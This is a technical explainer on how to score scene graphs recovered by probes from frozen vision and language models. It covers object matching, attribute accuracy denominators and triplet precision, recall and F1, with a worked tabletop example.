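# Metrics for scoring how much of a scene graph a probe recovers from a model's representations

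## Scene graphs, probes and what there is to score

A scene graph describes a scene as a directed graph. Its nodes are the objects, each with a class label such as "cup" and attributes such as "red". Its edges are the relations between objects, each labeled with a predicate such as "on" or "left of". An edge and the two nodes it connects form a triplet, written (subject, predicate, object), for example (cup, on, table). Direction matters because (table, on, cup) describes a different scene.

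Most of this vocabulary, and nearly all of the scoring rules, come from computer vision, where researchers train systems to produce scene graphs from photographs. In *Scene Graph Generation by Iterative Message Passing*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2017) adopted a definition that Johnson and colleagues wrote for image retrieval in 2015, in which nodes are bounding boxes with object categories and edges are pairwise relationships. In *Neural Motifs*, Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017) expressed the same definition as a set of boxes, a class label for each box and a set of labelled relationships, with a "background" predicate for pairs that have no edge. Neither definition includes attributes, although Visual Genome, the collection of annotated photographs that both teams used, contains 2.8 million of them, along with 3.8 million objects and 2.3 million relationships, according to Kumar, Mundu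 and Singh (2021), *Scene Graph Generation with Geometric Context*. Some later definitions restore attributes, including the one in *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (2026), and attributes count as part of the graph here.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations of a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed. The usual choice is logistic regression, which takes an activation vector $h$ and outputs $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, the estimated probability that the property holds. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes decoding a concept from decoding a proposition. A classifier that tells pictures of cats from other pictures decodes the concept *cat*, but not the proposition that the cat sat on the mat. A scene graph contains propositions, so finding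 "red", "cup" and "book" in the activations does not recover a graph unless the method also links "red" to "cup". Propositional probes do this by first decoding the parts and then testing which of them belong together.

Even if a probe recovers the graph perfectly, the model may not rely on it. As Dan (2026) writes in *CueClash*, a linear probe shows what a representation makes available to a simple reader, but not that the model uses it. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) probed Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text, on rendered scenes where an object's height in the picture is a misleading cue to its depth. Their probe of the frozen activations picked the closer object in 99.0% of cases, while the model itself answered correctly in 42.8%.

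### From activations to a score

Four steps lead from activations to a score: read-out, assembly, matching and counting.

Reading out a scene graph requires a vector for each candidate object. Zou and Marttinen average the activations of all image tokens inside each object's mask to get $c_A$ and $c_B$ for a pair of objects, then train the probe on the standardised difference $c_A - c_B$. The probe's accuracy on rendered scenes is above 97.3% at every language layer of Qwen3-VL-8B above the embeddings, and its accuracy on photographs is between 82.9% and 91.7%.

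The choice of pair feature limits which predicates a probe can recover. If the feature is the difference $c_A - c_B$, swapping A and B reverses its sign, which suits "closer than" or "left of". But "next to" holds in both directions or in neither, and a linear probe on the difference cannot classify both cases correctly. Its raw score is $w^\top(c_A - c_B) + b$, so the scores for the two orders add up to $2b$. That sum would have to be positive for adjacent objects and negative for non-adjacent ones, but $b$ is the same for every pair. This probe's failure on "next to" therefore comes from its design and is not evidence about the model.

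In the assembly step, the researcher turns scores into a graph by deciding which candidates count as objects, which label and attributes each one gets, which triplets to keep, and how to order them. With $n$ candidate objects and $|P|$ predicates, there are $n(n-1)|P|$ predicate scores, or 48 for four objects and four predicates. *A Review and Efficient Implementation of Scene Graph Generation Metrics* (Lorenz, Schön and colleagues, 2024) keeps this conversion strictly separate from the metric. Earlier implementations worked directly on the predicate scores, so a system could not set the ranking of its own triplets.

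Recovered objects have no identifiers linking them to true objects, so the next step is matching. Matching assigns each recovered object at most one true object, typically one of the same class whose location overlaps enough with its own. Any recovered or true object left over is called unmatched.

The metric then compares triplets. In the scheme of Lorenz and colleagues, it first selects some of the recovered triplets, such as the fifty most confident. It replaces the recovered objects in them with their true counterparts, deletes every triplet in which either object has no counterpart, and compares the rest with the true triplets. Because selection comes before deletion, the deleted triplets still take up places in the selection. The score for the dataset is the average over images. Missing one object can mean missing several relations, since a triplet can't be recovered without both its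 objects. In a photograph that Zellers and colleagues discuss, the detector missed a house, and five true relations were lost as a result.

The true graph also has gaps. In the version of Visual Genome that Xu and colleagues prepared, only 1.6% of all possible object pairs have a predicate label. After they restricted it to the 150 most frequent object categories and 50 predicates, an average image had about 11.5 objects and 6.2 relationships. A recovered triplet that is missing from such a graph may still be true of the picture, so vision papers mostly report recall, the share of true triplets that a system finds. Rendered scenes are better in this respect. Dan computes the truth of every statement from the scene graph that generated the image and throws out borderline cases, so triplets labelled false can be relied on to be false.

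### What the system receives at the start

Vision papers report the same metrics under three settings, which differ in how much of the true graph the system gets for free:

- In predicate classification (PredCls) it gets the true boxes and their class labels, and predicts only the predicates.
- In scene graph classification (SGCls) it gets the boxes alone, and predicts labels and predicates.
- In scene graph generation (SGGen, which some papers call scene graph detection or SGDet) it gets nothing except the image.

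The fifty most confident predictions of Xu and colleagues' trained generator include 44.75% of the true triplets in PredCls, but only 21.72% in SGCls and 3.44% in SGGen. Object detection probably accounts for much of the drop from SGCls to SGGen. When Zellers and colleagues rebuilt the generator with their own detector, edge model and box filtering, PredCls rose by about a third, to 59.3%, and SGGen rose sixfold, to 20.7%.

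An easier variant, predicate detection, also gives the system the list of object pairs that have an edge. With that list, MotifNet, the trained generator that Zellers and colleagues propose, scores 96.0%, compared with 81.1% in PredCls. Both scores are counted over fifty triplets and allow several predicates per pair. Knowing which pairs are related is thus a good part of the task.

Probes on frozen models differ in the same way. In text, the word "cup" sits at a known token position and also names the object, so a probe on known positions gets both location and label and resembles PredCls. The probes of entity states in the language models BART and T5, from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), work this way. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an even easier task, with sentences such as "The cup is above the book" and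 a separate probe for each of six relations at each layer. With one pair per sentence, this is close to predicate detection, and since the relation word is part of the input, high accuracy may show little more than that the representations retain information about that word.

A fixed list of objects, like known positions, avoids the need for matching. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses 100 probes on the last token's activations, one for each object in a fixed vocabulary. Each probe predicts which of seven boxes holds its object, or that the object is absent. In the paper's example, eight objects are present, so the other 92 probes should output "not present". Because each probe is assigned to a named object, its output can be scored without matching, even though the probes aren't given token positions.

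For image patches, the probe's task depends on whether the researcher supplies masks. True masks give the object locations, so a probe that also had to recover the class labels would be doing SGCls. Zou and Marttinen's depth probe has an easier task, because they choose the two objects and the probe predicts a single predicate. Its accuracy above 97% should therefore be compared with predicate detection results, and it is little evidence of how much of a full graph one could recover from the same activations.

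Without masks, the patches have to be grouped into objects first, and the set-up becomes SGGen. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tests whether the activations support such a grouping. Its probe projects the activations of two patches through two learned matrices and uses the dot product to decide whether both patches belong to the same object. According to *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), such probes reach well above 85% accuracy on the vision model DINOv2, but the signal weakens as the distance between the patches grows, which affects large objects most. A long table, for example, could plausibly be split into two nodes.

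Some studies use no nodes. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) trains linear probes on every image patch and every question token to predict either the answer to a question about a diagram or a "no answer" symbol. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, probes for a single relation in activations averaged over all token positions. Both designs can show that a relation is readable, but they don't produce a graph whose parts could be matched and counted.

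Some vision models divide an image among vectors called object slots, ideally with one object per slot. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) trains a two-layer network for each property on frozen slots. Slots have no order or labels, and a slot may not hold exactly one object, so a slot probe also resembles SGGen, with the model under study acting as the detector. The probe therefore requires matching slots to true objects. *When Slots Compete* (2026) matches them by predicted class and position in one task and by mask overlap in another.

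### Probes for a scene tree

Older work probed for the shape of the scene's structure and left out the predicates. *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT* (Milewski, de Lhoneux and Moens, 2022) probed UNITER and ViLBERT, two early models that process image regions together with a caption, for a "scene tree" derived from the caption's grammar. A parser first produces the caption's dependency tree, in which each word is attached to the word it depends on. The whole image becomes the root of the scene tree. Each phrase that describes an image region then attaches to the nearest such phrase above it in the dependency tree, or to the root if there is none.

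Two probes try to recover this tree from the region embeddings. The distance probe learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$(B(h_i - h_j))^\top (B(h_i - h_j))$$

approximates the number of steps between regions $i$ and $j$ in the tree. The depth probe uses the squared length $(Bh_i)^\top (Bh_i)$ to approximate how far region $i$ lies below the root. For both, Milewski and colleagues report the rank correlation between predicted and true values. For distances they add the share of tree edges recovered, ignoring direction and label.

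The result was mostly negative. Depth scores were slightly above the baselines, but distance scores fell from layer to layer and stayed below what the same probe achieved on the object detector's features before either model had processed them. The target is open to question, since a caption's grammar is an indirect guide to how a scene is structured. The larger limitation for scoring is that the tree has no predicates, so it does not distinguish "cup on table" from "cup under table", and none of the triplet metrics applies to it.

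### The tabletop example

The examples for all the metrics that follow use one small invented scene containing a red cup, a blue book, a brown table and a white lamp. The available predicates are "on", "under", "left of" and "next to". In the two graphs below, each row is a subject and each column is an object.

**True graph**

| | cup | book | table | lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cup** (red) | | left of, next to | on | |
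| **book** (blue) | | | on | left of |
| **table** (brown) | | | | |
| **lamp** (white) | | | on | |

**Recovered graph**

| | cup | cup2 | book | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cup** (red) | | | next to, left of | on |
| **cup2** (red) | | | | on |
| **book** (green) | left of | | | on, under |
| **table** (brown) | | | | |

The probe has missed the lamp, turned the blue book green and produced a second red cup, cup2, that does not exist. With true masks it could have made only the colour error, so this is a probe in the SGGen setting. Seven of its 48 predicate scores survive the cut-off:

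| Rank | Recovered triplet | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cup on table | .95 |
| 2 | cup2 on table | .90 |
| 3 | book on table | .85 |
| 4 | cup next to book | .80 |
| 5 | cup left of book | .70 |
| 6 | book under table | .40 |
| 7 | book left of cup | .30 |

A rule that limits each ordered pair to one predicate prevents a probe from predicting both "book on table" and "book under table", which contradict each other. It does not catch the contradiction between "cup left of book" and "book left of cup", because they belong to different ordered pairs. The rule can also discard a correct answer, since two predicates are true of the cup and the book in the same direction. With the lamp missing, the predicate probe cannot recover "lamp on table" or "book left of lamp".

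The true graph is also incomplete, as human annotations tend to be. It has "cup next to book" but not "book next to cup", and it has no "under" relations, although the table is under three things.

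## Matching recovered objects to true objects and scoring their attributes

In the tabletop example, both graphs have a row labelled "cup", but the two rows may describe different objects because cup2 is also a red cup.

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* that a model can learn the objects in images without labels if, among other conditions, each pixel depends on at most one object and no object splits into parts that share no information. They count a model as successful if for every true object vector $z_k$ there is one slot $j$ with $\hat z_j = h_k(z_k)$, where $h_k$ is a smooth, invertible function. The proof does not determine which $j$ goes with which $k$, so scoring even an ideal model needs a separate matching step. Since $h_k$ need not be linear, a linear probe may also fail to read an object's colour from a slot that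 fully encodes it.

### Correspondence that the set-up provides

A probe that is given known token positions or true masks cannot miss or invent an object, so its attribute accuracy is the share of attributes it gets right. This score measures how well a lamp's colour, for example, can be read once the lamp's location is given, but not whether the model separates the lamp from the table behind it.

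Some models have no separate vector for each object. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) probed variational autoencoders, which compress a whole image into one vector, so their probe outputs the properties of all objects at once, in $K$ blocks. In one of their two scoring methods, they sort the true objects by a canonical order of properties and compare block $k$ with object $k$.

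Sorting objects in a fixed order reveals information about the properties used to sort them. If the sorting starts with horizontal position, for example, a probe that ignores the image can still predict that the first object is on the left. Dittadi and colleagues found that the advantage over random guessing was not negligible for the properties that come first in the order.

### Greedy matching by class and overlap

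When the probe has to find the objects itself, location is the usual evidence for a match. The standard measure of overlap between two regions $A$ and $B$, whether boxes or masks, is intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that share no area. SGBench, the scoring package of Lorenz and colleagues, uses it to match objects greedily. For each recovered object, SGBench selects the true object with the highest IoU among those with the same class label, and accepts the pair if the IoU exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. If several recovered objects are paired with the same true object, SGBench keeps the pair with the highest IoU and leaves the other recovered objects unmatched.

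Suppose that in the tabletop example the recovered cup and cup2 have IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6 with the true cup, and the recovered book and table overlap well with their true counterparts. The true cup is the best match for both recovered cups, so it is paired with the one that has the higher IoU. This gives three matched pairs (cup, book and table) and leaves cup2 and the lamp unmatched.

An object that loses out gets no second choice, which can cost a match when objects of one class stand close together. Take two true cups, A and B, and two recovered cups with these overlaps:

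| | true cup A | true cup B |
|---|---|---|
| **recovered cup 1** | .70 | .60 |
| **recovered cup 2** | .80 | .30 |

Both recovered cups are initially assigned to A, but only the match with recovered cup 2 is kept. Recovered cup 1 is left unmatched, although it overlaps B enough to match it, and B counts as missed. This can only happen where true regions overlap, as boxes often do. If the true masks are disjoint, no recovered mask can have an IoU above 0.5 with two of them, because it would have to share more than half of its own area with each.

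Because SGBench matches objects only if their classes agree, a probe that locates the table exactly but labels it "desk" is scored as missing one object and adding a spurious one. Class accuracy over matched objects is also always 100% under this rule, so scoring class labels requires matching on location alone.

### Hungarian matching

The Hungarian algorithm chooses all pairs together. Dedhia and Jha (2024), in *Neural Slot Interpreters*, write the problem as follows, for slots $S^1,\dots,S^K$, object properties $P^1,\dots,P^K$ and a cost function $\mathcal{C}$:

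$$U^* = \arg\min_{U} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{C}\left(S^i, P^{U(i)}\right)$$

Here $U$ ranges over all one-to-one assignments, and the algorithm finds the one with the lowest total cost in polynomial time. If the cost is $1-\mathrm{IoU}$, both true cups are now matched. Pairing recovered cup 1 with B and recovered cup 2 with A gives a total cost of $0.4+0.2=0.6$, while the opposite pairing gives $0.3+0.7=1.0$, so the algorithm returns the first pairing.

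With $M$ objects and $K$ slots, Dittadi and colleagues fill an $M \times K$ matrix of costs and minimise the sum of $\min(M,K)$ entries. The algorithm therefore makes as many pairs as possible, however poor the matches. The tabletop example has four true and four recovered objects, so the algorithm pairs cup2 with the lamp. Unless the researcher removes that pair afterwards, the lamp counts as found, with the class "cup" and the colour red. If cup2 were white, the probe would get credit for the colour of a lamp it never found. Hungarian matching therefore needs a minimum overlap, as the greedy procedure does.

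Dedhia and Jha object to the one-to-one rule because it assumes that every slot holds a single object. Their method assigns each object description to the slot with which it has the largest dot product in a shared space, so several objects can share one slot. They use this assignment for training. As a scoring rule, it would give full credit to a slot that mixes the book with the lamp, so it is better suited to testing whether the information is present than whether the model represents the objects separately.

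*When Slots Compete* shows how much the one-to-one rule matters. It tests a method for merging slots that attend to the same part of an image, using two segmentation scores. Mean best overlap compares each true mask with whichever predicted mask overlaps it most, while mean IoU uses the Hungarian algorithm to make one-to-one pairs and averages over them. Adding the method to a model called SlotDiffusion raised mean IoU from 57.2 to 64.5 but lowered mean best overlap from 61.5 to 60.5. Mean IoU therefore ended up higher than mean best overlap, even though a mask's best overlap can never be lower than its overlap with an assigned partner, so the two averages cannot cover the same masks with the same weights.

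### When the matching cost contains the scored attributes

Dittadi and colleagues compare two cost functions for matching slots to objects. Mask matching uses the negative cosine similarity between a slot's mask and an object's true mask, while loss matching uses the probe's prediction error, summed over all of the object's properties.

Loss matching needs no masks, but it is circular, because it picks the pairs that make the errors smallest and the evaluation then counts those same errors. A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that every scene has four objects, that each has one of four colours at random, and that colour is the only property in the cost. With a fixed correspondence, guessing is right 25% of the time. Now let a probe output red, blue, brown and white for every scene without looking at it. Under loss matching it gets one object right for each different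 colour in the scene, on average

$$4\left(1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4\right) \approx 2.73$$

out of four, or 68%. Even independent random guesses reach about 54%.

Dittadi and colleagues note that matching can inflate scores for their autoencoders, because the algorithm can pair a constant but varied set of guesses with objects they happen to fit. They therefore train a constant output under each matching rule and use its score as the baseline. Matching could also inflate the score of a probe that reads slots one at a time, if the slots differ enough to produce varied guesses. The inflation shrinks as the matching cost includes more properties, because a guess must then fit an object on all of them at once. Leaving the scored attribute out of the cost removes the circularity for that attribute.

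Even so, this practice is still in use. For one of its tasks, *When Slots Compete* matches slots to objects using a cost that combines the class prediction with the squared distance between predicted and true centres, then reports class accuracy and how well the centres fit. On PASCAL VOC photographs, merging slots raised class accuracy from 74.3% to 77.0%. The matching raises both accuracies, so the difference between them is more informative than either one alone.

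*Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* (2022) uses both loss matching and mask matching, during training as well as for scoring. Loss matching chooses the first pairs based on the errors of an untrained probe, and assumes that training will correct them. Mask matching avoids this problem but depends on good masks, and many of the models in that study split objects into too many pieces.

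Dittadi and colleagues made the largest direct comparison, training 250 models on five synthetic datasets. They fitted probes, from linear ones to networks with three hidden layers, on 10,000 images per model and tested them on 2,000. For each matching rule, they calculated the rank correlation across models between property prediction and segmentation quality. The two rules gave broadly similar correlations, but the correlation with the adjusted Rand index, a segmentation score, tended to be stronger under mask matching. This is expected, since bad masks then also lead to bad matches. Similar rank correlations don't show that the rules give similar scores, because one rule could score every model higher without changing their order.

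### Matching without locations

Some recovered graphs have no boxes or masks, so their objects can be matched only by class labels and relations. In *Location-Free Scene Graph Generation*, Özsoy, Holm and colleagues score such graphs from Pix2SG, a trained system that generates a scene graph token by token. If each class occurs only once, the labels determine the matching. When several objects share a class, Özsoy and colleagues compare the objects' neighbourhoods in the graphs.

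Their search starts from the true object with the most relations and considers every recovered object of the same class. For a true object $t$ and a candidate $r$ it computes

$$\frac{|N(t)\cap N(r)|}{|N(t)|}$$

where $N$ lists the object's relations as pairs of a predicate and the class at the other end. The search keeps the $B$ best candidates, tries each of them in turn, and repeats the procedure with the remaining objects. Of all the complete matchings that result, it keeps the one with the highest recall. With $B=1$ this is greedy matching, and once $B$ equals the number of true objects in the most common class it is exhaustive. Özsoy and colleagues use $B=3$, because larger values hardly changed the scores on Visual Genome.

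In the tabletop example, the true cup has the neighbourhood (left of, book), (next to, book), (on, table). The recovered cup has all three pairs and cup2 has only (on, table), so the search finds the same three matches as box overlap.

Hungarian matching would be a poor substitute here, because it needs a cost for each pair of objects that does not depend on the other pairs. Whether a recovered man is the right man may depend on which frisbee he is holding, and that depends on how the frisbees are matched. In one example with several men and frisbees, the same recovered graph has a recall of 0.50 under the best matching and 0.17 under a poor one.

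Dropping locations also makes the test easier. A recovered "cup on table" can match any cup on any table, so a probe that has only learned what usually stands on tables would do fairly well. The generator of Xu and colleagues scored 20.7% in SGGen when Zellers and colleagues rebuilt it, and 30.8% in the location-free evaluation by Özsoy and colleagues. Both scores use fifty triplets on Visual Genome, but the implementations differ, so the gap is a rough indication at best.

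### Choosing the alignment that maximises the score

Semantic parsing, the task of turning sentences into graphs of their meaning, has long chosen alignments by the score they produce. Its standard metric is Smatch, which Cai and Knight introduced in 2013. Smatch breaks a graph into triples, and class labels and attributes become triples too, such as (x, colour, red). Opitz (2023), in *SMATCH++*, defines it for two graphs $a$ and $b$ as follows. Let $a^{map}$ be the graph $a$ after a one-to-one map has replaced its nodes with nodes of $b$. Then

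$$F=\max_{map}\,|a^{map}\cap b|,\qquad P=\frac{F}{|a|},\qquad R=\frac{F}{|b|}$$

and the final score is $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$.

The true tabletop graph has 14 triples: four classes, four colours and six relations. The recovered graph has 15 because it contains seven relations. Pairing the cup, the book and the table with their namesakes gives nine shared triples: three classes, two colours and four relations. Smatch finds a tenth by also pairing cup2 with the lamp, which makes "cup2 on table" match "lamp on table". This raises $F_1$ from 0.62 to 0.69, even though the probe missed the lamp.

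In *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations*, Zeman and Gamba (2026) criticise Smatch for pairing as many nodes as possible, which matches unrelated nodes whose attributes can't be meaningfully compared. Their method pairs nodes that annotators have linked to the same words of the sentence. It pairs nodes without such a link only if they have the same concept label, and it leaves some nodes unpaired.

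Zeman and Gamba compared automatically converted graphs with hand-made ones for 209 English sentences. Smatch gave an $F_1$ of 32.39, and their word-based method gave 25.05. Smatch paired all 1,501 converted nodes, while the word-based method paired 1,157. When Zeman and Gamba counted only the triples of paired nodes, the word-based score rose to 33. Most of this eight-point difference therefore depends on whether unpaired nodes stay in the denominator, not on the quality of the graphs.

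One of the two researchers checked the 203 unpaired nodes of one document and judged that 82% were correctly left unpaired, because they had no proper partner among the other unpaired nodes. This supports the criticism, though the check was small and the researcher had an interest in the result. The word-based method works best when most nodes have words. In the collection they used, the share of nodes without words ranges from 10% in Czech to 53% in Sanapana. A probe on text activations would have the same trouble with objects that the text implies but never names.

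Finding the best alignment is also harder than Hungarian matching. Let $x_{ij}=1$ if node $i$ of one graph is paired with node $j$ of the other, and 0 otherwise. The number of shared triples is then

$$\sum_{i,j} u(i,j)\,x_{ij}+\sum_{i,j,k,l} b(i,j,k,l)\,x_{ij}x_{kl}$$

where $u$ counts the classes and attributes that $i$ and $j$ share, and $b$ counts the relations that become shared when $i$ goes with $j$ and $k$ with $l$. Without the second sum, the Hungarian algorithm would solve the problem. The products in the second sum make it NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

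The usual Smatch program uses hill climbing. It starts from some alignment, repeatedly makes the reassignment or swap that raises the score most, and stops when no change raises it further. The result can fall short of the best alignment, and the output does not show by how much. Opitz shows that integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, is feasible in a standard evaluation. The tabletop example has only 24 complete alignments, so all of them can be tried, but the 11 or 12 objects in an average Visual Genome image have between 40 and 480 million. An exact solver is worth using to compare probes on different layers, because a search that stops early could understate one layer's score more than another's.

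Both graphs also have to follow the same conventions. The guidelines for one family of meaning graphs let annotators write a relation such as location either as an edge or as a node with two edges. Opitz converted a reference collection fully into each form. The two versions mean the same thing, but their Smatch score was 73.8 instead of 100. Graph edit distance, which also doesn't fix the alignment in advance, is sensitive to this choice too.

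### Attribute accuracy and its denominators

Once the matching is fixed, scoring attributes is mostly counting. In the tabletop example, cup2 and the lamp are unmatched, and the probe gets the colours of the cup and the table right but the colour of the book wrong. The fraction of colours it gets right depends on whether the total includes the unmatched objects.

| Divide by | Colour accuracy | Missed objects lower it | Spurious objects and duplicates lower it |
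|---|---|---|---|
| matched objects | 2/3 | no | no |
| true objects | 2/4 | yes | no |
| recovered objects | 2/4 | no | yes |
| all objects, each matched pair counted once | 2/5 | yes | yes |

Both scores are 2/4 only because the probe missed as many objects as it added. Without cup2, accuracy over recovered objects would be 2/3, while accuracy over true objects would stay at 2/4.

The share of true objects that have a match is instance recall. Lorenz and colleagues define it with the mapping $L$ from recovered objects $M_{out}$ to true objects $M_{gt}$:

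$$\mathrm{InstR}=\frac{|\{m\in M_{out} : L[m]\in M_{gt}\}|}{|M_{gt}|}$$

Instance recall, which is 3/4 here, connects the two most common accuracies. Accuracy over true objects equals accuracy over matched objects times instance recall, or $2/3 \times 3/4 = 2/4$. If a paper reports any two of these numbers, readers can calculate the third.

Accuracy over matched objects can favour a probe that finds only the easy objects. Suppose each scene has four large objects and six small ones, and colour can be read correctly from 90% of the large objects and 50% of the small ones. Probe A finds only the large objects, so it scores 90% over matched objects and 36% over true objects. Probe B finds all ten objects and reads an average of 3.6 colours correctly from the large ones and 3.0 from the small ones, so it scores 66% on both measures. B scores much lower than A over matched objects, even though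 it recovers everything A does plus three more colours per scene. Raising the confidence threshold for counting a candidate as an object can be enough to make B miss the small objects and score the same as A.

Misses in real models do follow such a pattern. In *When Slots Compete*, the model still has trouble finding mainly very small objects. For the paper's second probing task on frozen slots, object recognition, the researchers assign each pixel to the slot with the highest attention and match the resulting masks to true objects with the Hungarian algorithm on IoU. Class predictions therefore don't affect the matching. The researchers then drop every pair with an IoU below 0.1, which leaves some objects out and could affect the scores. Merging slots raised class accuracy from 80.5% to 83.0%.

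Merging changes the masks, so it can change which objects pass the cut-off. If a few hard objects fell below 0.1 after merging, accuracy would rise with no improvement in the slots. To catch this, the protocol lists the share of true objects matched as a metric to report beside accuracy, but the results table gives only class accuracy and box overlap, so the 2.5-point gain is hard to interpret. The study's other probing task has no such cut-off and shows a similar gain, which makes a pure selection effect less likely.

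A researcher can also restrict the denominator in advance. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduces a model with seven slots and tests it on photographs that may contain many more objects. For its property probes, it keeps only the six largest objects in each image, so that each could have a slot. All models are then scored on the same objects, which makes the comparison fair. But the scores hold only for large objects and are little evidence of how well a probe would recover a full scene graph.

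Annotators do not label every attribute, and in Visual Genome at least a million objects have no attribute labels. Colour accuracy over true objects should count only those with a colour label, because a recovered colour for an unlabelled object cannot be scored as right or wrong. Where objects have several attributes, a single pooled accuracy gives the most weight to whichever attribute annotators labelled most often. Reporting accuracy separately for colour, material and other attributes avoids this.

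### Missed, spurious and duplicate objects

The lamp, a missed object, lowers instance recall and also limits triplet recall to 4/6.

With the overlaps assumed above, cup2 is a duplicate, a second recovered object for a cup that already has a match. If the probe had placed it on an empty part of the table, it would be a spurious object, one that corresponds to nothing in the scene. Instance recall is 3/4 in both cases, and so is the share of recovered objects that have a match, but the two errors have different causes. A duplicate usually comes from splitting one object in two, and everything the recovered graph records about cup2 is true of the real cup, whereas a spurious object describes a cup that does not exist. The two errors can't be distinguished without locations, so a score that doesn't use locations has to report them together.

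Duplicates are common in slot models, which often start with more slots than a scene has objects. On MOVi-E, a synthetic dataset with many objects per scene, the model in *When Slots Compete* starts with 25 slots and merges about eight per image because they overlap. Even after merging, active slots outnumber true objects, partly because some slots hold background. Counting these background slots as spurious objects would be unfair to the model, so the study's set-prediction probe can also predict "background".

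The overlap threshold also affects the classification. Suppose a model splits a long table into two equal halves. Each half has an IoU of 0.5 with the table. If a match requires an IoU above 0.5, the table counts as missed and both halves as unmatched. With a threshold of 0.1, one half matches and the other is a duplicate. Scores at two thresholds would show whether a probe's misses are mostly objects that the model split.

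### What a missing object implies about the model

The model's activations may represent a lamp even if the lamp is missing from the readout. The grouping step may have merged the lamp with the table. One-to-one matching allows only one partner per recovered object, so the lamp would count as missed even if the merged vector contained its colour. The probe may also have detected the lamp but labelled it a vase, predicted a box with an IoU of 0.48, or assigned it a confidence just below the cut-off.

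The variational autoencoders studied by Dittadi and colleagues have no vectors for single objects, so a readout that relies on such vectors would miss every object. Probes on the whole-image vector still predicted some properties well above the baseline, including colour and size in CLEVR, a dataset of rendered solids. These probes generally did worse than probes on slots, and Dittadi and colleagues conclude that the information is present but harder to use.

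The simplest way to narrow down the cause is to rerun the probe with the lamp's true mask. If the probe now recovers the class and colour, the activations contained them and the probe had failed to find the object. If it still fails, the information is more likely to be absent, but this result applies only to that layer and that kind of probe, and the model may encode facts about the lamp in activations outside the mask.

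Dittadi and colleagues changed the colour, texture or shape of one object per scene to something absent from the models' training data. Predictions for the changed object often became much worse, while those for the other objects hardly changed. Training new probes on the changed scenes did not significantly improve the predictions. Retraining should have helped if the old probes had merely failed to generalise to the new appearance, so the loss was probably in the representation itself.

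## Triplet precision, recall and F1

Once the objects are matched, comparing two graphs becomes a comparison of two sets. Let $B$ be the set of true triplets and $A$ the set of recovered triplets, with each matched object renamed after its true partner. A triplet in both sets is a true positive (TP), one found only in $A$ is a false positive (FP), and one found only in $B$ is a false negative (FN). "Cup2 on table" is a false positive because cup2 has no true partner. The usual scores are

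$$P=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN},\qquad J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of recovered triplets that are true, and recall $R$ is the share of true triplets that the probe recovers. F1, which Smatch also uses, is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$ and stays close to the lower one. The Jaccard index $J$ is the number of shared triplets divided by the number that occur in either graph. Exact match is 1 if $A=B$ and 0 otherwise.

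If the probe in the tabletop example keeps every triplet with a confidence above 0.5, it keeps five. Four are true, "cup2 on table" is false, and the lamp's two relations are missing. Precision is therefore 4/5, recall 4/6, F1 8/11, the Jaccard index 4/7 and exact match 0.

For a single scene, F1 and the Jaccard index contain the same information:

$$J=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

The Jaccard index equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$. With $E=FP+FN$, we have $2-F_1=(2TP+2E)/(2TP+E)$, and dividing $F_1$ by this gives $TP/(TP+E)$, which is the Jaccard index. The Jaccard index is lower than F1 except at 0 and 1, so a Jaccard index of 0.57 in one paper and an F1 of 0.73 in another may reflect the same performance.

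Exact match gets harder as scenes grow. If a probe gets each triplet right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, it gets all of a six-triplet scene right 83% of the time and all of a thirty-triplet scene right 40% of the time. Some researchers instead count exact matches per object or per state, which gives partial credit.

### Choosing the threshold

The tabletop scores depend on the cut-off of 0.5. Other cut-offs give these results:

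| Threshold | Triplets kept | True positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .92 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | .17 | .29 |
| .75 | 4 | 3 | .75 | .50 | .60 |
| .50 | 5 | 4 | .80 | .67 | .73 |
| .35 | 6 | 4 | .67 | .67 | .67 |
| .20 | 7 | 4 | .57 | .67 | .62 |

Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall, so a probe's recall is highest when it rejects nothing. Ranked recall, the subject of the next section, addresses this by fixing the number of triplets, while F1 penalises every extra triplet.

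Adding a triplet to the probe's output raises the expected F1 only if the triplet's probability of being true, $p$, is greater than $F_1/2$, so a confidence of 0.5 has no special status. The extra triplet increases the numerator of F1, which is twice the number of correct triplets, by $2p$ on average, and the denominator, $|A|+|B|$, by 1. At an F1 of 8/11, a further triplet is worth keeping if its chance of being true exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36. "Book under table", at 0.40, would have been worth including if the confidences were accurate probabilities, although here it is false and lowers F1.

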